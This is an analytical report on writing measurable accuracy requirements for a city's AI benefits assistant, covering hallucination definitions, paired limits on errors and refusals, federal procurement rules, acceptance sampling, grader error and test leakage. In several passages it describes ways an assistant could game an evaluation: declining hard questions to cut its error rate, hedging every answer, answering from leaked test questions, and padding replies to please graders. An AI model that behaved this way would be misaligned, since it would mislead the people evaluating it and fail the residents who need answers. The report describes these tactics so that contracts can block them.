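Stanford (2026) reported feedback on 100 discharge summaries drafted by a hospital tool, which identified hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%. A hospital that allowed errors in at most 2% of summaries would have accepted the tool if it counted only "hallucinations" but rejected it if it counted "inaccuracies". The 21 sources reviewed in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* also defined hallucination differently, which is partly why the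 review did not pool their results.

Even when an error is clearly defined, some errors matter more than others. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a medical summary that wrongly describes the patient's wife as vomiting, which probably won't affect the patient's care. Reiter argues that a system with more errors overall can be the better one if fewer of them do damage. The requirement therefore needs severity classes, and where they are divided can change the result substantially. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, 10 of 19 hallucinations were major (they affected diagnosis or management), so counting only major errors would nearly halve the rate.

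Abridge, which sells AI-written clinical notes, has its reviewers judge separately how well the conversation supports a claim and how serious the error would be if the claim were unsupported. This separation is worth copying. A benefits adviser can first decide whether an answer conflicts with the rules, and then what could happen to a resident who relied on it. An adviser who makes both judgements at once may be tempted to mark an answer correct because the mistake seems trivial.

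No definition covers everything, so the draft should include borderline examples with rulings. The city might rule as follows:

- An answer that understates a weekly payment by a few cents because of rounding is a minor error.
- An answer that applies last year's income limit is materially wrong if the new limit would change the result.
- An answer that is correct but leaves out a deadline two weeks away is materially wrong.

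The third ruling matters because vendors often treat accuracy as covering only what a system states. In the Stanford feedback, the one summary that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm recorded a patient's switch to oral antibiotics but omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the tablets as a precaution for something else. Independent reviewers then decided that the summary posed no risk.

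That disagreement is why the fifth step is to name the grader and a way to settle disputes. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a NIST pilot in which expert annotators and people who had tried the systems both rated the risk of invalid outputs on a ten-point scale. For one application, the users gave 5.00 and the annotators 3.58. For another, the annotators gave 3.52, and testers who had deliberately attacked the system gave 2.24. Neither kind of grader was consistently stricter, so if a contract doesn't specify who grades, the result will depend on who is chosen later.

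Shumaker's guide proposes a good standard for the wording, which is that two reasonable parties should draw the same conclusion from the same results. The city can test this with little effort by having two advisers who had no part in the drafting mark 30 sample answers separately. Wherever their marks differ, the drafter adds a sentence or another borderline example. Some disagreement will remain, so the pass mark has to allow for grader error.

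### A hallucination rate without a shared definition

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' care. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company's later advertising put "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and "severe" ones below 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate.

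In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and signed an agreement that imposed no financial penalty but required clearer disclosure of how it describes its products' performance. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the hallucination rate was the "sole focus" of the agreement and that the company had stated the rate accurately. It also argued that the industry still lacked a risk classification for hallucinations.

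The argument about a missing classification is a weak defence for a company that was advertising a rate to three decimal places, but it does locate the problem. The attorney general's office disputed whether the number was right, and nobody can settle that without three definitions behind it:

- Severity. "Critical" and "severe" might be two classes or one, and the line between a severe hallucination and an ordinary one could account for most of the rate.
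- The unit. Pieces' chief executive spoke in 2023 of errors per million summaries. A rate per sentence or per claim would be much lower for the same software.
- The grader and the stage. Pieces described a process with human supervision. A count taken after staff have corrected the drafts measures the software and the staff together.

Pieces had announced 5.4 million summaries by the time of the agreement. Up to 5,400 of them would contain severe hallucinations at a rate of 0.1%, and up to 54 at a rate of 1 per 100,000. The software may have improved a hundredfold between the two figures, or the company may have counted differently. A hospital that saw only the advertised figures could not tell which had happened, and confirming the lower rate would have meant reading hundreds of thousands of summaries.

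### The limit, and what the system must still do

Once the city has defined the failure, it can set a limit on the failure rate. An overall limit of 2% protects the average resident but can leave a minority badly served. If parents who share custody ask 5% of the questions, the assistant could get 40% of theirs wrong and everyone else's right, and still meet the limit. The requirement therefore needs separate limits for the groups the city most fears failing. These can be looser than the overall limit, because small groups yield fewer test questions.

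The last step is to state what the assistant must still do. Suppose 90% of residents' questions are routine and the assistant gets 1% of those wrong, while the other 10% are hard and it gets 25% of those wrong. Overall it gets 3.4% wrong and fails. If the vendor sets it to decline every hard question, only 1% of its answers are wrong and it passes easily. But the residents with the most complicated lives then go without answers to their hard questions.

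Now add a second limit, that the assistant may decline at most 5% of questions. It must answer at least half of the hard ones, and its error rate comes to

(0.90 + 1.25) / 95 ≈ 2.3%

so it fails, and the vendor can pass only by improving the answers. The two measures work as a pair because the easiest way to improve one makes the other worse.

Systems that sort cases need a different pair of limits, one on missed cases and one on false alarms. Say the city also buys a tool that flags possible fraud, and 10 in every 1,000 claims are fraudulent. A tool that flags nothing would be right about 99% of claims but catch no fraud. It could meet a limit on false alarms, just as a tool that flags every claim could meet a limit on missed fraud. To meet both limits, a tool has to distinguish fraudulent claims from legitimate ones.

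US law already requires federal agencies to use a "balanced set of performance indicators" for each of their goals, as Ho, Martin and Tagal point out. They also describe how the Social Security Administration fell short of this. The agency set a headline target of deciding initial disability claims in 215 days and planned to use automation to get there, but its plan had no measure of how accurate the automated steps were. It tracked overpayments and underpayments in aggregate, under a separate goal. A tool that handled claims faster but less accurately could therefore help the agency meet its target.

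Paired limits, such as those on errors and refusals, should stay separate. If the city combined errors and refusals into one weighted score, a vendor could offset bad answers by refusing fewer questions. But each extra limit gives a good system another chance to fail through bad luck, so it makes sense to add one only where a vendor could plausibly meet another limit by doing worse on what the new one measures.

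### "Truthful" as a federal requirement

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), known as M-26-04, sets rules for US agencies that buy large language models. Vought directs the White House Office of Management and Budget, and the document implements a July 2025 executive order. Models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

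The stated purpose of M-26-04 is for the government to buy models whose outputs are reliable and free from ideological bias. Compliance is checked mainly through documents. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, summary "cards" about the model, system or data, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more can request the vendor's own bias tests and benchmark scores. Vought has practical reasons for this approach. Agencies often buy models through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained them, and he wants to avoid making vendors hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. The rules also cover almost every government use of language models, so no single error limit would suit every case.

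The weakness is clearest where Vought tells agencies to make certain requirements material to payment, because the ones he lists are about documents. A vendor could deliver every document on time even if its model is often wrong.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves, although an earlier memorandum required independent evaluation of AI purchases. Hickok also objects that Vought sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, and notes that the one for xAI's Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Hickok's other criticisms are that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", which spares most of the large developers for now, and that complaints go to the vendor. The last criticism is a little too strong, since agencies must also create a process for their own staff to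 report bad outputs, but members of the public may well be able to complain only to the vendor.

Hickok also objects that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. This matters less for a requirement, because a buyer can compare a model's answers with a set of correct ones without knowing how the model arrived at them.

Agencies could have supplied the missing numbers when they put M-26-04 into practice. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, tells them to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" but gives none. In the attached standard clause, the contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, which is a promise about effort. The contractor must also run bias tests on "Contractor provided,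 government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves it unclear who writes the tests. But the clause does make payment conditional on compliance with the principles themselves, and contractors must fix repeated inaccuracies at their own expense.

Other parts of the government have followed. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a draft clause from the government's central purchasing agency, and that its "unbiased AI principles" were among the points at issue. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the same two principles in October 2026.

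A testable version would have to be specific to one use. For an agency's internal help desk, with purely illustrative numbers, it might read:

> On factual questions drawn at random from those staff asked in the past quarter, at most 3% of answers may contradict the reference answer that the agency's specialists wrote beforehand. Where the specialists recorded the evidence as incomplete or conflicting, at least 90% of answers must acknowledge this. Where they recorded it as clear, at most 5% may express doubt.

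The last two sentences are a paired measure. Without the second, a model could meet the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty by hedging everything.

Neutrality is harder to test. M-26-04 and the Energy Department's clause both mention prompt pairs, which are two requests that differ only in their political side, such as asking for the best case for one party's bill and then for the other's. Graders who don't know the purpose of the test can compare how fully the model helps with each. The requirement should limit the pairs to questions of value or advocacy, because where the evidence favours one party's factual claim, a truthful answer will not treat the two sides alike. Testing outputs cannot show whether a developer *intentionally* encoded a judgement, but Vought's documents about training and system instructions are the right kind of evidence for that.

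### The city's requirement, badly and well written

A first draft might say:

> The assistant shall be accurate and reliable. The Vendor shall demonstrate an error rate of at most 2%.

Besides showing only its best version, a vendor could write the questions and mark the answers itself. After the seven steps, the text is longer:

> 1. **Purpose.** This requirement exists so that residents do not miss benefits they are entitled to or claim money they must later repay.
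> 2. **Questions.** It covers every question about a City benefit that a resident puts to the assistant in English or Spanish, however incomplete or badly spelled. This includes questions about more than one benefit or about rules that changed in the past 90 days. Schedule A lists the only exclusions.
> 3. **Version.** It applies to the version residents use, with the same model, settings, tools and documents. That one version must meet all the limits below, and every official test run counts.
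> 4. **Answer.** One answer is everything the assistant tells a resident about one enquiry, including its replies to follow-up questions. A reply that only declines or refers the resident elsewhere is a refusal, not an answer.
> 5. **Failure.** An answer is materially wrong if, under the rules in force that day, a false statement or omission in it could lead a reasonable resident to lose a benefit, miss a deadline or claim money not owed. It is also severely wrong if it tells an eligible resident that she does not qualify. Schedule B gives borderline examples.
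> 6. **Method.** The assistant must work out each answer from the current rules and the resident's circumstances, and keep a record of the sources it used. An answer taken from test materials counts as materially wrong even if it is correct.
> 7. **Grading.** Two benefits advisers mark each answer separately. If they differ, or if the Vendor contests a mark within ten working days and cites the rule it relies on, a benefits lawyer whom both parties named in advance decides.
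> 8. **Limits on errors.** At most 2% of answers may be materially wrong and at most 0.5% severely wrong. Within each group in Schedule C, at most 4% may be materially wrong.
> 9. **Limits on refusals.** The assistant may refuse at most 5% of the questions that the rules and the resident's facts settle, and at most 10% within each group in Schedule C. The advisers identify these questions before they see any replies.
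> 10. **Evidence.** The City judges compliance by the acceptance test and by samples of answers in use. Passing the test is evidence that the assistant meets this requirement, but does not replace the requirement.

The purpose clause helps the lawyer interpret the other clauses. Most of the remaining phrases each block one way a vendor could pass the test without serving residents.

| Phrase | What a vendor could do without it |
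|---|---|
| "however incomplete or badly spelled" | Perform well only on tidy, exam-style questions |
| "rules that changed in the past 90 days" | Rely on memorised rates and limits |
| "more than one benefit" | Tune for each benefit alone and ignore how they interact |
| "the only exclusions" | Call each failed question out of scope afterwards |
| "the version that residents use" | Submit a stronger model for the test |
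| "That one version must meet all the limits" | Show accuracy from one version and few refusals from another |
| "every official test run counts" | Repeat the test until a run passes by luck |
| "everything the assistant tells a resident about one enquiry" | Split or pad replies to dilute the errors |
| "or an omission" | Leave out the difficult part of an answer |
| "under the rules in force that day" | Defend an outdated answer as correct when the vendor trained the model |
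| "even if it is correct" | Benefit from an answer key that the assistant found |
| "whom both parties named in advance" | Dispute every mark until the city gives up |
| "at most 0.5% severely wrong" | Use up the whole 2% on the most damaging errors |
| "Within each group" | Neglect a small group whose questions are hard |
| "may refuse at most 5%" | Send every hard question to the benefits office |
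| "before they see any replies" | Argue that each refused question had no clear answer |
| "does not replace it" | Treat a pass as the end of its obligations |

The limits of 0.5%, 4%, 5% and 10% are provisional. The city can't set the final limits until it knows how many questions it can test, since a stricter limit takes more questions to check. Small vendors may not bid on a contract with ten clauses and three schedules. For a low-risk tool, such as one that drafts internal memos, the city could reasonably keep only the clauses on questions, failures, errors and refusals.

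### Aims that resist measurement

Some aims seem impossible to measure only because of their original wording. "The assistant shall explain things clearly" cannot be tested as written, but the city could show answers to 50 residents, ask each what they would do next, and count how many choose the right step.

Other aims really are hard to test. The city wants the assistant to respond safely to a resident in crisis, but such conversations may be so rare that a random sample would include none. The city can invent a few for the test, but a good result on those proves little about real ones. A process duty, meaning a duty to take certain steps whatever the results, is more useful here. Ho, Martin and Tagal cite legal scholars who favour this kind of oversight for AI in general, with impact assessments and audits instead of fixed performance standards.

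Process duties are easy to satisfy on paper. Ho, Martin and Tagal describe how federal agencies required to set their own performance goals learned to choose ones they could reliably meet, and the exercise often turned into paperwork. A requirement for "reasonably designed processes" has the same flaw, because a vendor can usually describe some process as reasonable. A process duty needs to specify an action, a deadline and a record that someone can inspect. The city could write: "Within two working days of a report that the assistant mishandled a resident in crisis, the Vendor shall review the conversation, correct the fault and send the City a record of both."

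Expert review suits qualities that people recognise but can't easily define, such as whether an answer treats a resident with respect. Shumaker's guide recommends combining a few numerical limits with a scoring system for qualities like tone and completeness. A panel could compare the assistant's replies with those of human advisers without knowing which are which, and the city could require that the panel rate the assistant's at least as highly. The panel should include people who have claimed benefits, since the NIST pilot suggests that experts and users notice different things. A vendor can still tune the assistant to please the panel, for instance by giving answers with little substance in a warm tone, so a good rating should never make up for exceeding the limit on errors.

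The vendor's requirement should not include the city's ultimate aim, that residents receive what they are entitled to. That outcome depends on the application forms, the staff and the residents as much as on the assistant, so the city needs a comparison group to measure the assistant's effect. It could launch the assistant in half its districts first and compare how many eligible residents claim in each half. If the assistant meets every limit but claims don't rise, the vendor has still done its job, and the city should examine its forms.

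## Setting the threshold and the number of test cases

The city has limited materially wrong answers to 2%, but it still has to decide how many answers the advisers will mark and how many may be wrong before the assistant fails. If the city asks 100 questions and passes the assistant when at most two answers are wrong, an assistant that gets 4% of residents' questions wrong, twice the limit, will pass 23% of the time. One that gets only 1% wrong will still fail 8% of the time.

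Manufacturers and their customers had this problem long before AI, because they had to accept or reject whole shipments after inspecting a few items. Their method, acceptance sampling, works for AI systems with few changes.

### Sample size, acceptance number and the two risks

The simplest plan has two numbers, a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The tester draws n cases at random, counts the failures, and passes the system if there are no more than c. In the rule above, n is 100 and c is 2.

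Let p be the system's true failure rate, meaning the share of all questions within the operating conditions that it would get wrong. If the cases are a random sample of those questions, the probability of exactly d failures follows the binomial distribution:

P(d) = [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence of d failures and n − d successes, and the fraction is the number of such sequences. The tester adds P(0) through P(c) to get the probability of passing. With 100 questions and a true failure rate of 4%, the probability is 1.7% for no failures, 7.0% for one and 14.5% for two, for a total of 23%.

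An operating characteristic curve plots the probability of passing against the true failure rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives an example plan that samples 52 items and passes the shipment if at most 3 are defective. A shipment with 5% defective items passes 74% of the time, and one with 10% passes 22% of the time. A steeper curve separates good systems from poor ones more sharply, but it requires more test cases for a given kind of test.

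To choose a plan, the buyer picks two failure rates: p₁, which is good enough to accept, and p₂, which is too poor. The vendor's risk, α, is then the chance of failing at p₁, and the buyer's risk, β, the chance of passing at p₂. The plan has to satisfy two equations:

1 − α = P(at most c failures, if the true rate is p₁)

β = P(at most c failures, if the true rate is p₂)

No formula gives n and c directly, but a short computer program can find them by trial and error. Buyers typically set each risk between 1% and 20%, according to NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* The gap between p₁ and p₂ matters as much as the risks do. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, from the US Air Force's graduate school, warns that people who ignore this gap can misjudge risk.

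### What a 2% limit takes to check

Suppose the city wants a buyer's risk of 5% at a failure rate of 2%. The smallest test that achieves this allows no failures. With n questions, the city needs 0.98^n to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least 149. But an assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, would fail at least one of the 149 questions, and so be rejected, about 78% of the time.

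The city needs to test about 1,570 answers and allow at most 22 failures to have a 95% chance of passing an assistant that fails 1% of the time and a 95% chance of rejecting one that fails 2% of the time.

| True failure rate | 100 answers, at most 2 wrong | 149 answers, none wrong | 1,570 answers, at most 22 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% pass | 47% pass | over 99.9% pass |
| 1% | 92% | 22% | 95% |
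| 1.5% | 81% | 11% | 43% |
| 2% | 68% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 42% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 23% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Twenty-two failures in 1,570 answers is a rate of 1.4%, so the assistant has to score well under 2% to pass. An assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 2% meets the vendor's promise but fails the test 95% of the time. The city could favour vendors instead by setting p₁ at 2% and p₂ at 4%, which takes only about 785 answers with the same acceptance number, but an assistant at 3% would then often pass. Since wrong answers harm residents, the stricter plan seems right for benefits, provided that the city publishes it before vendors bid so that they know to aim for 1%.

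If two advisers each spend ten minutes on an answer, marking 1,570 answers takes about 520 hours of their combined time. The city can reduce the number of answers to about 950 by accepting 10% for both risks. A narrower gap between the two rates requires more answers. Distinguishing an assistant with a 1.5% rate from one with a 2% rate takes roughly 7,400 answers with both risks at 5%.

A sequential plan can also save work. After each answer, the tester decides whether to pass the system, fail it or continue. Using a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the city could pass the assistant after 291 answers without a failure, and require about 69 more answers for each failure. It would fail the assistant if five answers were wrong within the first 56, six within the first 125, and so on. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would need about 850 answers on average, and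 one with a 2% rate about 680, at roughly the same risks as the fixed plan. The drawback, as NIST points out, is that nobody knows in advance how many answers will need checking. The stopping rule also has to be fixed beforehand, because a vendor who can end the test whenever the tally looks good could pass by luck.

### Failures too rare to sample

The city provisionally limited severe errors to 0.5% of answers. It can check that limit on the same 1,570 answers with an acceptance number of 3, which gives a buyer's risk of just under 5%. An assistant that makes severe errors in 0.1% of answers would pass about 93% of the time.

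A limit of 1 in 1,000 would be much harder to check. Even with no failures allowed, the city would have to mark 2,995 answers to keep the buyer's risk at 5%. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 would then pass only 22% of the time, and it would need a rate of about 1 in 58,000 to pass 95% of the time. At the same 5% risk, a test that allows no failures needs about 3/p cases for a limit of p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A limit of one in a million therefore takes about three million cases, and is of little use in a requirement unless someone will mark that many answers.

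Rare harms need other kinds of evidence. When the harm arises only in an unusual situation, the city can test that situation directly and multiply:

P(harm) = P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

Suppose one conversation in 5,000 involves a resident in crisis, and the assistant handles 100 invented crisis conversations without a failure. The city can then be 95% confident that the failure rate in such conversations is below 3%, which puts the rate across all conversations below about 6 in a million. The result holds only if the estimate of one in 5,000 is right and the invented conversations resemble real ones.

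Testers who try to provoke the failure can also find problems that random questions would miss, though their success rate is a poor guide to how often residents will run into the problem. Where possible, the city should also ask for a safeguard that engineers can inspect, such as a rule in ordinary software that sends a person any message mentioning self-harm. Reports of near misses after launch can add evidence about harms too rare to test for beforehand.

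### Retries and near-duplicates

All of these risks apply to a single test. An assistant with a 5% chance of passing has, over five independent attempts, a chance of at least one pass of

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The attempts are close to independent if the city draws fresh questions each time. If it reuses the questions, the vendor can repair the answers that failed. A vendor who has improved the assistant between attempts deserves another chance, but the city can't easily tell improvement from luck, so the contract has to limit retests and the test plan has to account for them. If the city permits five attempts, it can lower the acceptance number from 22 to 18, which keeps the combined buyer's risk at about 3%. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would still pass 77% of the time on the first attempt and about 95% of the time within two.

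Near-duplicate questions weaken a test less visibly. It is cheap to have a language model rewrite each question ten ways, but an assistant that gets one version wrong will probably get several others wrong too. Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and failures within a group have a correlation of r. If a single result has variance v, the sum of m results has variance

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv[1 + (m − 1)r]

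The term in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative. If the city builds its 1,570 questions from 157 originals with ten versions each, and r is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 285. With the acceptance number still at 22, the buyer's risk rises from 5% to roughly 30%.

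This can happen without anyone cheating. Questions about the same rule, or from the same resident, are related in the same way. The simplest remedy is to draw one question per enquiry. Where related questions are unavoidable, the analysis has to treat each group as one unit.

### Right once and right every time

Running the same question several times creates another kind of near-duplicate. Repeated runs measure how stable an answer is, but they provide much less information about questions outside the test.

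NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the institute's February 2026 guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a system does on the questions in the test, while "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The city needs generalized accuracy because its requirement covers whatever residents ask. The margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because the test questions are only a sample of that population. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor who quotes the narrower margin overstates how precisely the test measures performance on residents' questions.

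Suppose the tester runs N questions k times each. Let B be the variance that comes from some questions being harder than others, and W the variance between runs of the same question. The variance of the measured failure rate is

(B + W/k) / N

Running each question more times reduces only W, while adding questions reduces both W and B. Suppose an assistant has a true failure rate of 2% and B makes up 60% of the total variance. Running 1,570 questions once each gives a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. Running 314 questions five times each also produces 1,570 answers to mark, but gives a standard error of 0.65 points. The city should therefore run each question once and spend its money on new questions.

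Repeated runs make more sense when good questions are scarce or marking is automatic. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), from the job site Indeed, recommends three or five runs per case. To calculate a 95% confidence interval, the tester draws cases at random from the test, with replacement, keeps all the runs of each chosen case together, and recalculates the score. The tester repeats this many times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Treating every run as a separate case would make the interval too narrow.

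NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a system's ability and each question's difficulty together. These can give narrower margins and help find faulty questions. In one comparison, AI models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and a task about whether arguments were logically valid, but their results on the table problems varied more between questions and less between runs of the same question. The method relies on more assumptions than a simple count does, and the parties to a contract could dispute each one. A count of failures is therefore safer for deciding payment, and the city can use the mixed model beforehand to look for bad questions.

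A requirement also has to specify how to score repeated runs. If an assistant gets a question right 90% of the time, its chance of at least one right answer in four independent runs (pass@4) is 99.99%, but its chance of four right answers (pass^4) is only 66%. A vendor would prefer to report pass@4, but a resident who receives one wrong answer doesn't benefit from a right answer in another run.

At Google, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. To pass a family, a model must answer all four versions correctly in each of four attempts, or 16 out of 16. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each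 solved every family at least once. Under the strict rule, they passed an average of only 85.8% of families.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have passed about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a small number of families. If the city's assistant fails in the same way, most of its errors will fall on a few kinds of resident. Concentrated errors are more unfair than evenly spread ones, but also easier to find and fix.

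The benchmark's failure rates do not carry over directly to a benefits assistant. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Their method for calculating margins of error is worth following, however. They resampled whole families of questions 10,000 times, so that four related questions never counted as four independent pieces of evidence (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

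Test settings can affect scores more than chance does. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that benchmark scores can move by 1 to 3 points between identical runs and by more than 5 points when the testing software changes. A large test with a low failure rate would vary less between runs, but a five-point change would be larger than a 2% limit itself. The city should therefore hold the testing software and the sample size constant.

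### Errors by the grader

So far, the calculations have assumed that the grader is always right. Two numbers describe a real grader. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly wrong answers that the grader marks wrong, and specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable answers that it marks acceptable. If the true failure rate is p, the observed rate a is made up of failures caught and false alarms:

a = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

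Solving for p gives a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen proposed for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% marks 4% of the assistant's answers wrong, the corrected error rate is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. In 10,000 answers, about 256 would be truly wrong. The grader would catch about 205 of those and wrongly fail about 195 good answers, so nearly half of the recorded failures would be false alarms.

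Such a grader would make the city's test almost useless. A perfect assistant would appear to fail on 2% of answers, so it would fail the 1,570-answer test 95% of the time. Adjusting the acceptance number would help, but an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would have an observed rate of 2.8%, and one with a true rate of 2% would have an observed rate of 3.6%. Telling them apart at 5% risk would take about 5,400 answers.

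The correction is also unreliable at low failure rates. If the grader's specificity were 97%, the same observed 4% would mean a true rate of 1.3%. If it were 99%, the true rate would be 3.8%. A one-point error in measuring specificity could therefore decide whether the assistant appears to meet the limit, and measuring it that precisely takes hundreds of carefully checked answers. The correction is useful for showing how much grading errors matter, but it is a poor basis for deciding payment.

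Vendors of automatic graders usually quote an agreement rate, which can be misleading. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for how robots behave around people, a model judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the items checked, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. That may be good enough for comparing robots, but a 10% disagreement rate is five times the city's error limit. If 2% of answers are wrong, a grader that approves everything would agree with a perfect grader on 98% of answers while catching no errors, like the fraud tool that flags nothing.

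Human graders need checking too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British clinical examination for doctors, in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass or fail result in 25. In another study it cites, 28 people who graded programming work using the same marking guide showed almost no consistency with one another.

Marking in two stages is usually better than correcting the total afterwards. An automatic grader set to fail doubtful answers can mark everything first. Advisers then check every answer it fails and a random sample of those it passes. The sample of passes is essential because the city's requirement lets the vendor contest marks, and the vendor will contest only failures. If those challenges remove all the false alarms while a fifth of the real errors stay undetected, an assistant with a true error rate of 2% will appear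 to have a rate of 1.6%. Its chance of passing the 1,570-answer test then rises from 5% to about 31%.

### Where the 2% comes from

If a city expects 100,000 questions a year and sets a limit of 2%, it is accepting up to 2,000 materially wrong answers. Many officials would find that number easier to judge than the percentage. They may also ask how often the city's phone staff are wrong, since an assistant that is wrong less often could help residents even if it misses an ambitious target.

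A human baseline depends heavily on the mix of questions, and also on who answers them. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark on understanding social behaviour in videos, five people each answered the same 300 questions. Their individual scores ranged only from 84% to 87%, but their combined accuracy ranged from about 79% on one type of question to 92% on another. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, cautions that its human accuracy may vary between populations, partly because some people are more familiar with the subject matter.

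Humans also make mistakes on questions that are "easy for humans". The people who checked the starting questions for *Humanity's First Exam* averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, as Faisal reports, even though the benchmark kept only questions that at least three of four of them had answered correctly. The best models scored higher on a single attempt, so a vendor could truthfully call such a model "better than human" while it repeatedly failed some simple questions.

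A requirement that the assistant be "at least as accurate as a benefits adviser" lets the vendor choose the adviser. A new recruit without the rulebook is much easier to match than an experienced adviser who can look things up. The city should have its regular staff answer a random sample of questions under normal working conditions, and mix their answers with the assistant's so that the graders don't know which is which.

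The baseline also has a margin of error. If advisers get 9 of 300 questions wrong, their measured error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.6%. It is better to measure the staff once, choose a fixed limit with that range in mind, and put the number in the requirement. If the contract compared the assistant with staff at each test, the pass mark would vary by chance, and the assistant could pass because the advisers made more errors than usual.

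### Limits for groups of residents

The city also limited materially wrong answers to 4% within each group it fears failing. If parents who share custody ask 5% of all questions, a random sample of 1,570 will include only about 78 of theirs. With so few questions, a 5% buyer's risk allows no materially wrong answers, so an assistant that gets 1% of these parents' questions materially wrong would fail the test more than half the time.

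To pass an assistant with a 1% failure rate and reject one with a 4% rate, with a 5% risk of error in each case, the city needs 261 answers per group and an acceptance number of 5. With six groups, however, an assistant with a 1% failure rate in every group would fail at least one of the six tests about 26% of the time. Raising the sample to about 390 answers per group, with an acceptance number of 9, lowers that chance to about 4% and keeps the risk of passing an assistant with a 4% failure rate at 5% in each group.

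Most of these answers must come from extra questions drawn only from the group concerned. The extra questions should not count towards the overall limit, because adding 312 of them for parents who share custody would raise that group's share of the sample from 5% to 21%, and the overall failure rate would no longer describe the city's residents. Refusals do not count as answers, so the city keeps drawing questions for every limit on errors until it has enough answers to mark.

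| Limit | Answers to mark | Acceptance number |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% materially wrong | 1,570 | 22 |
| At most 0.5% severely wrong | The same 1,570 | 3 |
| At most 4% materially wrong in each of six groups | About 390 per group | 9 per group |

The group tests could more than double the amount of marking, so the city should include only groups for which it has good reason to expect trouble. An assistant that is materially wrong in 1% of answers in every group, and severely wrong in 0.1%, would meet all the limits in the table about 85% of the time. Allowing one retest on fresh questions would raise that to about 98%, but would also nearly double the buyer's risk on the 2% limit, to just under 10%.

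## Building a held-out test and keeping it clean

The sample sizes above apply only if the assistant has not seen the questions before the test. If some questions have leaked to the vendor, a poor assistant can pass.

### What a leak does to the result

Suppose a share L of the questions has leaked and the assistant gets all of those right. If its true failure rate is p, the test will show a failure rate of about

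(1 − L) × p

If half the test questions have leaked, an assistant that gets 4% of residents' questions wrong appears to get only 2% wrong. An assistant with a true error rate of 2% should pass the city's 1,570-answer test only 5% of the time, but it passes 95% of the time if half the questions have leaked, and about 14% of the time if just one in ten has.

A selective leak does more damage. The assistant that gets 1% of routine questions wrong and 25% of the hard ones, which make up a tenth of the test, gets 3.4% wrong overall. If only the hard questions leak and it then answers them all correctly, it appears to get 0.9% wrong.

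### Drawing, splitting and sealing the questions

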